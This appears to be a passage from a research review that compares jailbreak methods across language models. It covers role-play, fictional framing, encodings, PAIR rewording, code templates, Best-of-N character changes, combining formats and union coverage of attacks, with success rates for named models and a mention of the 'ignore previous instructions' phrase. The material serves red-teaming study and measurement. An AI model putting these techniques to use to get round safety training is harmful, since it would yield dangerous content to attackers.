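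*HARC* also examined PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly rewords a request, and found a third pattern. PAIR's prompts pushed the harmfulness signal below zero but increased the refusal signal, and the model answered anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a jailbreak must weaken the refusal signal before the answer starts. With both PAIR and the persona, the two signals became strong again during the answer, but too late to stop it. Shallow alignment would predict this, because safety training does little to make a model switch to refusing once it has started to answer.

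*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents more direct evidence against the idea that jailbreaks turn off safety features. It traced how information flowed through a model and compared four measures of change with attack success. The only measure that predicted success was how far the attack rerouted the path from the prompt to the answer (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). Suppression of safety features did not predict it (r = −0.127, p = 0.503).

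The correlations and p-values imply a sample of only about 30, too small to rule out a modest effect of suppression. Testing four measures also raises the chance that one will appear to predict success by luck. The result doesn't directly contradict the role-play study, since a weaker difference between harmful and harmless requests is not the same as suppression of individual safety features. But it is a reason not to treat a weak refusal signal as the cause of every jailbreak.

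It is unclear whether verse acts more like code or role-play, because the attention study did not measure the harmfulness and refusal signals. If a poem works mainly by avoiding explicit vocabulary, as the tests on Qwen3-14B suggest, the harmfulness signal should be weak, as with code. If the poetic form itself weakens refusal without obscuring the request's meaning, the harmfulness signal should stay strong, as with role-play.

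## Is the same format the most effective on every model?

Most of the experiments so far compared one unusual format with plain requests. In studies that test many formats on many models, some kinds of format work on most models, but the most effective format often differs from model to model.

### Many formats on many models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five public lists of requests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Two of the lists also supplied 56 jailbreak methods. A guard classifier judged each response nine times, and the study used the majority verdict.

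The team compared the methods on eight models from seven families. Three kinds of method worked well on most models: role-play, instructions that rule out a refusal or dictate how the answer begins (a form of prompt injection), and strings of tokens found by a search algorithm. One role-play wrapper had a 100% success rate on four models.

Encoded requests were less consistent. Methods that use Base64 raised the success rate 4.4-fold on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Two of these methods also raised it 4.1-fold on GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on, but those two also tell the model not to refuse, so the encoding may not explain the whole increase. Both models are also among the three safest in the study, and from a low starting rate, a 4.4-fold increase can add fewer percentage points than a doubling on a less safe model.

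Xu and colleagues ran 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and four methods each had the highest success rate on at least one model. One method succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. The method with the highest average success rate, 66.6%, failed every time on one model. A code-based method's success rate varied less, staying between 28% and 80% on all ten.

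To measure how evenly a method's success is spread over N models, the team used a concentration index:

C = Σ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

where αᵢ is the method's ASR on model i. With ten models, C is 0.1 if the method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, which seems to suggest that they all work broadly. However, the method that nearly always worked on six models and almost never on the other four also scored only 0.16, so the index can hide large differences.

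Some of these methods keep rewording a request until it works. They may find a different prompt for each model, so their success on many models doesn't show that any one format works on all of them. When Xu and colleagues sent prompts written for one model to another, the average success rate ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method.

### Recent frontier models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, trained a language model to write multi-turn jailbreak conversations, using only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the target during training. They then tried the conversations on newer models and labelled the strategies in a sample of successful attacks, using a list of 397.

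The most common strategy differed between GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was fictional framing on one model and a request for step-by-step instructions on the other two, which also shared many other strategies. On each model, the ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses.

These figures are shares of successful attacks, not success rates. A strategy that the attacking model uses often will account for more of the successes, even if it works no better than others. That could explain some of the overlap between the three models, but it is less likely to explain the differences.

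The same study also provides evidence that models share weaknesses, because many conversations still worked on models not used in the training. With one attempt per HarmBench request, the success rate was 68.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and between 10.7% and 45.3% on the three newer models. With ten attempts, it was 98.1% on Llama and between 35.2% and 89.9% on the others.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models in July 2026 and found even larger differences. They built 1,500 prompt designs from 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 by hand. They called a design universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

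Of the 1,000 random designs, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 designs was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the two vulnerable models, some techniques raised success rates in every area, while the effect of others depended on the model and the area.

The team tested these models through their developers' own services, which often include guard classifiers. A count of zero therefore doesn't show that the model itself would have refused, or which formats, if any, would work best on the two resistant models.

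### One wrapper on 23 models

A single wrapper can still work on many models. In 2026, an independent researcher tested one wrapper, unchanged, on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Its success rate was 84% to 100% on the nine most vulnerable models. Only responses with the highest possible StrongREJECT score counted as successes.

The 84% to 100% range covers only the models with the highest rates, and several of the other 14 never gave a fully harmful answer. The result shows that many models can fail under the same wrapper, but it doesn't show that most of them do.

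A wrapper's success on many models does not show that those models fail for the same reason. This wrapper combines six techniques, and the researcher removed them one at a time to see which mattered. One was important on nearly every model tested, which suggests a shared weakness. But the importance of the others varied, and five of the six mattered on at least one model. A wrapper that combines several techniques can work on many models partly because different models are vulnerable to different techniques.

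### Why models share some weaknesses and not others

Models from different developers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why they fail under different formats. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with nearly identical histories. The researchers started with 75 small models, three for each of 25 pretraining data mixtures. The three models for each mixture differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of every model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, to produce 150 models.

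Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the team measured how often the model didn't refuse, then calculated how closely these rates agreed between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. They also checked whether the best of 91 wrappers on one model was also the best on the other.

| Difference between the two models | Correlation | Same best wrapper |
|---|---|---|
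| Order of safety-training examples | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | – |

Chance differences in pretraining evidently have a large effect on which jailbreaks work, and also changing the pretraining data adds little further effect. But a correlation of 0.779 is still high. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 8% less often on a model with different pretraining data.

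These findings are compatible if several wrappers are almost equally effective. A small difference between models could then change which wrapper works best. This probably happens even between models from the same pretraining run, which agreed almost perfectly on individual prompts but had different best wrappers a third of the time. Comparing only the best format can therefore make models seem more different than they are.

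These 150 models all had a billion parameters and the same architecture and safety training. Models from different developers may have less in common. The study also counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, whether or not it was useful to an attacker.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that a jailbreak is more likely to work on two models if they represent prompts in similar ways. It measures that similarity by choosing a prompt and checking whether both models place the same other prompts closest to it. If separate pretraining runs produce slightly different representations, that might also explain why the best wrapper differs between models.

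### Are larger models less sensitive to format?

Larger models often have lower jailbreak success rates, but that doesn't mean that format has less effect on them. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested 12 models with 400 plain requests and then with the same requests inside published wrappers. These are the success rates for two model families:

| Model | Plain | With wrappers | Increase in odds |
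|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11-fold |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8-fold |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10-fold |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10-fold |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6-fold |

The wrappers added 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest. The last column instead compares the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. Pal uses the logarithm of this ratio:

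s = ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the success rate for plain requests and p₂ is the rate with wrappers. This shift was between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models. In terms of odds, wrappers had a broadly similar effect on large and small models, but the large ones started from a much lower rate.

Whether large models are "less sensitive" therefore depends on the measure. Percentage points are more useful for judging the danger because they show how many more requests get harmful answers. To compare a format's effect on models with different starting rates, odds are more useful.

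The remaining difference in odds is uncertain. The small models averaged a shift of 2.3 and the large ones 2.0, but Pal calculates that this gap would almost disappear if the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as harmful. Such errors matter more for large models because they answer so few plain requests. The small models also ran locally in compressed form, while the large ones ran on hosted services, so size may not explain all the difference in success rates.

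Other studies don't find a steady decline with size. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded most often on a medium-sized model in each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families (14, 9 and 12 billion parameters, respectively). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found lower rates for larger models overall, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance (Spearman correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

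Li and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in most of the families they tested. However, their overall score for each model uses the most successful of several attacks, including some that supply the start of the answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of prompt format.

Some of the disagreement may come from how judges treat confused answers. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and counted only complete answers to the original question as successes. Jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models couldn't follow the more complex prompts, as seemed to happen with some of the poems and code prompts described earlier.

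In Pal, 31% of the smallest model's responses were confused, neither clearly refusing nor clearly answering, and the judge counted some of them as successes. But this doesn't explain Pal's overall result. Even with all confused responses subtracted from the success rates, most of the small models averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones.

### Do newer models and reasoning help?

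Newer models tend to be harder to jailbreak, although there are many exceptions. Huang and colleagues found lower success rates for newer models, particularly within the same family. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the average success rate across all 13 methods was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 and 16.8% for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. But it was 61.8% for Qwen3-235B, which came out in 2025.

Jailbreak success can also depend strongly on format even when the average success rate is low. The success rate on o1-mini was 0% with two methods and 68.5% with another, so testing it with only one or two formats could make it seem either very safe or very vulnerable.

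Li and colleagues found improvements in recent Qwen, GLM and Mistral models, but three models released between July and September 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. Timm and colleagues found mixed results even between two versions of Grok. Ten of their hand-made designs were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer version had as many or more universal designs in the other four areas. A developer can evidently fix one weakness without making the model less sensitive to format in general.

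Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help models resist jailbreaks either. Li and colleagues compared four models with their reasoning modes on and off, using requests from SORRY-Bench. The average success rate was 9.3% without reasoning and 16.3% with it, but the second figure included harmful text in the reasoning, even if the model then refused. For final answers alone, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the increase came from the reasoning text.

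Reasoning made GPT-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS more resistant to jailbreak prompts but made several Qwen3 models more vulnerable. In the test of one wrapper on 23 models, turning on reasoning reduced the success rate from 99% to 24% on one model but raised it from 92% to 99% on another. Where the researcher could read summaries of the second model's reasoning, they seemed to show it developing a more detailed harmful answer rather than assessing whether to refuse.

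## Do two formats in one prompt work better than one?

No single format is the most effective on every model, but combining two blindly chosen formats in the same prompt rarely helps. In a test of 132 pairs on three models, at most 14% did better than either format alone. Combinations that people or search programs have picked for their effect do better.

### Early combinations

The idea that combinations are especially powerful goes back to 2023, when Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 using simple techniques alone and together. One combination of three techniques succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude, compared with 34% and 38% for the best of the three alone. A longer combination reached 94% and 81%. The combinations didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't parse such complicated prompts.

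The researchers built these combinations by hand from parts they expected to work together, so the results don't show how well an arbitrary pair would perform.

### What counts as synergy

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of plain requests, 15% of requests in format A and 25% of requests in format B. If combining the formats gives 20%, the combination works better than A alone but worse than B alone. If it gives 30%, it works better than either, but the formats still don't strengthen each other, because A adds 10 points to the 5% baseline and B adds 20, so their separate effects would add up to 35%.

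*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies programming tasks rather than jailbreaks, uses the standard statistical term for the difference between the actual and the additive result, an interaction effect. For two formats it is

I = Y₁₂ − (Y₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

where Y₁₂ is the result with both formats, Y₀ is the result with neither, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes each format makes alone.

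By this measure, the three-part combination from 2023 shows synergy on Claude but not on GPT-4. Adding up the separate effects predicts a success rate of 54% for Claude, below the actual 66%, and 75% for GPT-4, above the actual 56%. With only 32 requests, either gap could be due to chance.

### Every pair of twelve transformations

In May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues tested combinations without choosing promising ones first. They took 12 transformations and had a language model carry out each one from written instructions. For a pair, the second transformation rewrote the output of the first:

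p₂ = M₂(M₁(p))

where p is the original request. Order matters, so 12 transformations make 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. The team applied every pair to all 520 AdvBench requests and tested the results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's chat model. A response counted as a success only if automated judges found that it was unsafe and did what the original request asked.

Most of the transformations were weak alone. These are some of their success rates:

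| Transformation | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Simple role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Scrambled characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing accounts for much of the average. Without it, the other 11 average 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%.

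A pair of transformations had to meet two conditions to count as successful. The first, completeness, was that both transformations were still recognizable in the final prompt, since otherwise the pair was effectively a single transformation. Classifiers checked this and agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on a test set of 266 prompts. The second, validity, was that the pair had a higher success rate than either transformation alone. The pair didn't have to beat the sum of the two effects.

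Only about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) met both conditions, depending on the model. No pair beat both of its parts on all three models.

### How transformations interfere

Some pairs failed because the second transformation erased the first. If someone scrambles the letters in a question about baking bread and then has a language model turn it into a story, the model will probably spell the words normally, so the scrambling disappears. The scrambling can survive if the story comes first. In the experiment, most pairs that began with scrambled characters produced no prompts that kept both transformations. Changes to the meaning survived more often than changes to the characters. When a pair included a transformation that gives the model false information about what is acceptable, both transformations survived in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

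Other pairs kept both transformations and still rarely succeeded. One group combined an instruction to ignore previous instructions with translation, encryption, paraphrase or scrambled characters. Both parts remained in an average of 338 prompts, but the success rate was only 0.76%. Those four transformations averaged about 5% alone across the three models, so adding the instruction seems to have made them less effective. Perhaps models have learned to refuse prompts that contain this familiar attack.

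Whether a pair of transformations seems to help can depend on which of the two it is compared with. Adding fictional framing after a weaker transformation often raised the success rate well above that of the weaker one, but the pair still did worse than fictional framing alone. Reversing the order usually lowered the rate further. It is simpler to say that the weaker transformation made fictional framing less effective than to call fictional framing an amplifier of weaker transformations, as Bugnot and colleagues do. Their discussion also lists fictional framing among the techniques that produced synergy, which is hard to reconcile with the pair doing worse than fictional framing alone.

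### How reliable is the 5–14% figure?

The figure depends partly on a cut-off. Before comparing success rates, the team discarded pairs that fell below the median number of prompts with both transformations intact, which was 134 out of 520 on DeepSeek. This made the remaining rates more stable but meant that at most about half the pairs could qualify. Of the pairs that remained, roughly 10% to 28% had a higher success rate than either transformation alone.

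The comparison also uses different sets of requests. The rate for a single transformation covers all 520, while the rate for a pair covers only those where both transformations survived. If the models answer these requests more readily than the rest, a pair could appear to work better than either transformation alone even if combining them adds nothing. If the models answer them less readily, the comparison could hide a real gain. Recalculating the single rates on the same requests would fix this.

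Finally, any improvement counted as a success, however small. For a pair with 134 usable prompts and a success rate of 10%, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so some of the successful pairs may be due to chance. Chance successes would rarely recur on all three models, which may also partly explain the failure to transfer. Test design can matter even more than sampling error. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

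Combining two formats still doesn't look generally effective. The finding that most pairs don't help is much more reliable than the exact percentage or the list of pairs that did.

### Why was role-play so weak?

Simple role-play succeeded at most 8.3% of the time in this study, but role-play is among the most effective formats in other studies. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, the two categories with the highest average success rates were "role-play and templates" and "wrappers and schemas".

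Part of the difference comes from how researchers define role-play. Bugnot and colleagues' example is a sentence that gives the model an expert role, followed by the request. They count fictional scenarios as a separate transformation, which was by far their strongest. Many other studies group personas and scenarios together, and their wrappers often include detailed instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a part of a role-play wrapper that has little effect alone can have a large effect when the other parts are present.

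The rewriting may also have softened the request. In the study's role-play example, a request for malware becomes a request to simulate an attack to test a system. A model could answer the rewritten request helpfully without doing what the original asked, and the judges would then count the jailbreak as a failure.

A jailbreak prompt's success also depends on how the model was trained. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, one long role-play prompt succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. Claude even refused a harmless request inside the same kind of prompt, which suggests that its developer had trained it specifically against role-play.

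### Combinations that did help

The best evidence that two formats work better together than alone comes from prompts that keep them separate, so that neither can overwrite the other. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find personas that made models refuse less often. They put the persona in the system prompt and an existing jailbreak in the user's message.

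On GPT-4o mini, the persona reduced explicit refusals of AdvBench requests from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the rate of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. The model mostly stopped refusing openly but still did not give the harmful information. But adding the persona to the strongest existing method raised the success rate from 48.1% to 68.1%, about 20 points higher than expected from adding their separate effects.

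The team tried four existing methods on two models and two lists of requests. In 15 of these 16 comparisons, the combination did better than either part alone, by 4 to 27 points. The exception was a small drop on GPT-4o. A persona developed on GPT-4o mini also improved the strongest method on three other models, so some combinations transfer between models. But this persona came from a long search, whereas Bugnot and colleagues used their transformations unmodified.

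Other claims of synergy have weaker support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that combining three techniques raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 14.3% to 71.4%, or from one to five of seven harm categories. The paper gives a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so another could account for most of the increase. One pair of the techniques also succeeded in five categories, so adding the third produced no measurable gain.

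Counting which techniques appear together in successful jailbreaks doesn't show that they work better together than alone. *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (2025) found that a few pairs of persuasion techniques accounted for a large share of successful combinations, but that could be because the attackers used those pairs more often. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), people trying to break models combined techniques in most conversations. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 of them, 15.1% of which succeeded. People may have added techniques because the first ones weren't working, so these figures don't show whether combining them helped.

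### Newer models, longer chains and feedback

Bugnot and colleagues chose older models because newer ones might have blocked all the weak transformations, leaving nothing to compare. They describe their results as a lower bound on the threat from combinations. That bound is reasonable for a more skilled attacker on the same models, but it may not hold for newer models, which could be more resistant.

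Combinations could also become more useful to attackers as models become more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, some with several layers, on biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced scores more. If some combinations fail because the model can't follow them, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, that protection should weaken as models improve. The study measured answer quality, not refusal rates, so it doesn't show that combinations get past refusal more often on stronger models.

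The evidence on chains of more than two steps is mixed. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, tested random chains of text encodings on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, among others, and concluded that a chain was on average about as effective as a single encoding. The high success rates in that study, 84% to 91%, came from trying 25 chains per request. Repeated tries help even without combining formats. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), three wrappers used in separate queries succeeded on more requests than the best wrapper alone.

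In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) found that, among 10,460 combinations, those with more parts generally succeeded more often. However, a search program built the combinations using earlier successes as examples, so their average success rate reflects selection as well as length. Adding an arbitrary part to a prompt might not have the same effect. The best combinations for one model were also rarely as effective on another.

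Choosing tactics based on earlier results can work much better than choosing them at random. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a testing tool that has a language model rewrite a request using randomly chosen tactics from real users' prompts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares this random choice with a program that learns from the results of earlier attempts. Over 10,000 attempts on each model, the success rate was higher with the learning program than with random choice, at 57% versus 25% on Mistral-7B, 45% versus 9% on Llama-3-70B and 56% versus 18% on Llama-3.3-70B.

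The program chose the harmful requests as well as the tactics, so it could also raise its score by favouring requests that the model was more willing to answer. Separating the effect of the tactics from that of the requests would require a fixed list of requests, as in the test of 132 pairs, and a program that used feedback only to choose tactics.

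## How much does trying several formats add to trying one?

Two formats that interfere with each other in one prompt may still help an attacker who tries them in separate queries, because only one attempt has to work. How much the second format adds depends on how often it succeeds on requests where the first one failed. The two success rates alone don't show this, so researchers also need to record which requests each format succeeded on.

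### Best, mean and union

Suppose a tester sends a model ten harmful requests in three formats, once each:

| Format | Requests that get a harmful answer | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 40% |

Format A has the highest success rate, at 50%, and the mean across formats is 43%. But eight of the ten requests get a harmful answer in at least one format, so the union coverage is 80%. B and C have the same success rate, but B succeeds on two requests that A fails on, while C succeeds on only one.

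With the same three success rates, the union would have been 50% if B and C had succeeded only on requests that A already covered, and could have been 100% with less overlap.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a position paper from May 2026, recommends reporting union coverage together with a variant sensitivity measure:

sensitivity = (best − mean) / best

This value is 0 if all the formats work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. In the example, it is (50 − 43.3) / 50, or 0.13.

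Both measures depend on which formats the tester includes. A fourth format that never worked would lower the mean to 32.5% and raise the sensitivity to 0.35, without changing the best result or the union. Adding formats can't lower the union, so a union of 36 settings isn't comparable with a union of three.

### Three wrappers and 36 encodings

The same paper reports both measures for small open-weight models and 100 HarmBench requests. One experiment used PAIR, the automated rewording method, with three wrappers that told the rewording model to use role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. With up to three attempts per request, the wrappers succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests on Mistral-7B, but together they covered 88%.

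The other experiment used an attack that teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Its 36 settings varied the number of examples and how many letters the code left unchanged. The PAIR rows below cover nine settings because the team ran each wrapper with limits of one, two and three attempts.

| Method and model | Mean | Best | Sensitivity | Union |
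|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |

The union is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single setting in every row. On Mistral, every request succeeded with at least one of the 36 encoding settings.

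However, the union also uses more queries. Three wrappers with three attempts each can take nine queries per request, while the best wrapper alone takes at most three. Comparing one attempt with each wrapper to three attempts with a single wrapper is fairer. On Mistral, one attempt with each wrapper covered 48% of the requests, while three attempts with a single wrapper covered 53% to 69%, depending on the wrapper. On Qwen3-0.6B, one attempt with each covered 66%, more than three attempts with two of the wrappers (61% and 64%) but less than with the third (75%). With three queries, changing the wrapper did no better than using the best one each time. PAIR uses each failed attempt to revise the next, though, so three attempts with one wrapper are more than simple repetition.

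The three wrappers' successes also overlap about as much as they would by chance. If success with one wrapper had no connection with success with another, the expected union would be

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

where a, b and c are the three success rates. For Mistral this gives 49% with one attempt each and 93% with three, compared with actual unions of 48% and 88%. The wrappers do succeed on different requests, but this isn't evidence that each one suits a particular kind of request. A second run with the same wrapper might have added nearly as much, and the study doesn't test this.

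*ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption of independence to estimate the union of three formats instead of counting it. The estimate is 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for one of the formats. The assumption gave a figure five points too high on Mistral, so this estimate is probably closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

The encoding results are harder to interpret because six of the 36 settings left all 26 letters unchanged and so didn't encode the request. One of these six had the 81% success rate on Mistral, and together they covered 95% of the requests. The 30 settings with a real code raised the union by only five points on Mistral and two on Qwen3-0.6B, but by 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. The teaching examples may have weakened refusal by themselves, or the models may have answered many of these requests anyway. Testing the plain requests would have helped to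 distinguish these explanations.

The sensitivity figures also depend partly on the choice of settings. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 encodings never worked, which lowers the mean. For PAIR on Mistral, much of the 0.43 comes from including runs with only one or two attempts, and the sensitivity is 0.14 among the three-attempt runs alone.

Even a competent attacker who uses the strongest setting can try another after a failure, so the paper treats the best result as useful but not sufficient. A developer who fixes only the strongest setting may leave many requests exposed to the others. Other researchers usually can't calculate the union from published results, because most papers don't report which requests each setting succeeded on.

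### A union of code templates

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a union. It compares jailbreak methods using the same number of queries to the target. The eight CodeAttack templates were run once each at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same response to the same prompt, so differences between the results should come mostly from the templates rather than luck.

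On Llama-3.1-8B, one template succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench requests, and at least one of the eight templates succeeded on 95.5%. If another of the eight succeeds on more than 62% alone, the gain over the best single template is smaller than this 33.5-point difference. Across five models, at least one template succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests.

Using a guard classifier to judge the responses may have inflated the rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* does not use such classifiers as judges because they can react to harmful intent that an encoded exchange only repeats.

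Even many versions of a format may together succeed on few requests. He et al. also tested eight versions of a story-within-a-story format. At least one version succeeded on 56.5% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B, but the average across the five models was 24.1%, and on one model every version failed on every request. If a model reliably refuses one version of a format, it may refuse the others for the same reason.

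Gains also tend to shrink as the number of attempts grows. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots a "discovery curve" of the share of tasks an attacker has completed after each new strategy. It studies AI agents that use tools over several turns of conversation, so the strategies involve more than format. Qwen3-Next's average score for completing harmful tasks was 35.1 with a single prompt, 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten. The increase from five to ten is small enough to be due to chance.

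### Counting repeated draws

A tester can also repeat one format, since a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. To measure how much changing the format adds, researchers need to compare the share of prompts that succeed in at least one of several formats with the share that succeed at least once in the same number of attempts with a single format.

Suppose a tester has recorded M draws for a request, of which k were successful. The chance that N of these draws, picked at random, include at least one success is

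1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N draws from M. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten draws, for example, the chance of at least one success in three draws is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The average over all requests gives the expected ASR for N draws. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace this estimator to a 2021 study of models that write code. They note that it needs at least N recorded draws, so it can't predict the result of a larger test.

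The formula describes an attacker's chances only if each draw is a different attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that its code-format draws were not, because the format produced the same prompt every time and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The 100 draws recorded for each request were therefore essentially one attempt copied 100 times, with slight differences caused by how the software batched queries.

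The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. To check for this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of draws. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main results after the change. A low ratio suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, because a guard classifier may send the same message every time it blocks a request.

Repeated draws also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful would find at least one "success" for about 63% of requests after 100 draws, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues found harmful answers to half the plain requests within 100 draws. In the same test, a search for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, while one of the researchers informally read the answers and put the figure at about 42%.

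### Why the gains slow down

Requests differ in how readily a model answers them, and this limits the value of repeated draws. The overall success rate is the average of each request's own chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that half the requests succeed with probability 0.2 per draw and the other half with probability 0.001. The average is 0.1005, but the results are very different from those for a list where every request has that probability:

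| Draws | Half at 0.2, half at 0.001 | All at 0.1005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |

After a few dozen draws, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded and further progress depends on the hard ones.

*Depth, Not Breadth* found a similar pattern in tests without any defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, its code format succeeded on about 50% of draws, and random changes to the letters of the request succeeded on about 11%. Over 100 draws, the code format succeeded at least once on 95% of requests and the letter changes on 89%, which narrowed the gap from 39 points to six. If every request had been equally easy, both methods would have succeeded on practically all of them. On Gemma-2-9B, the gap narrowed less, from 48 points per draw (52% against 4%) to 35 points over 100 draws (97% against 62%).

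A test with one draw per request can therefore poorly predict the results of many draws. Feng and colleagues compared random letter changes with a method that uses a model trained to write jailbreaks. On GPT-4.1-mini, the trained method did better with one draw, but the letter changes were doing better by the 15th. After 1,000 draws, the letter changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained method on 75.2%.

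### Best-of-N

The random letter changes come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps the request readable but alters its capitalization, the order of characters within words and some individual characters. It sends new variants until one gets a harmful answer. These small changes don't create different formats, such as verse or code, but the study is still the best-known test of how much many weak attempts can achieve.

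With up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests, the method succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, it succeeded on 41% after 100 variants, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request. The researchers checked the flagged responses by hand but counted partial answers as successes. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced both, and some defences cut the rate sharply. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a defence lowered the success rate with 7,200 variants from 98% to 14% on Llama 2-7B.

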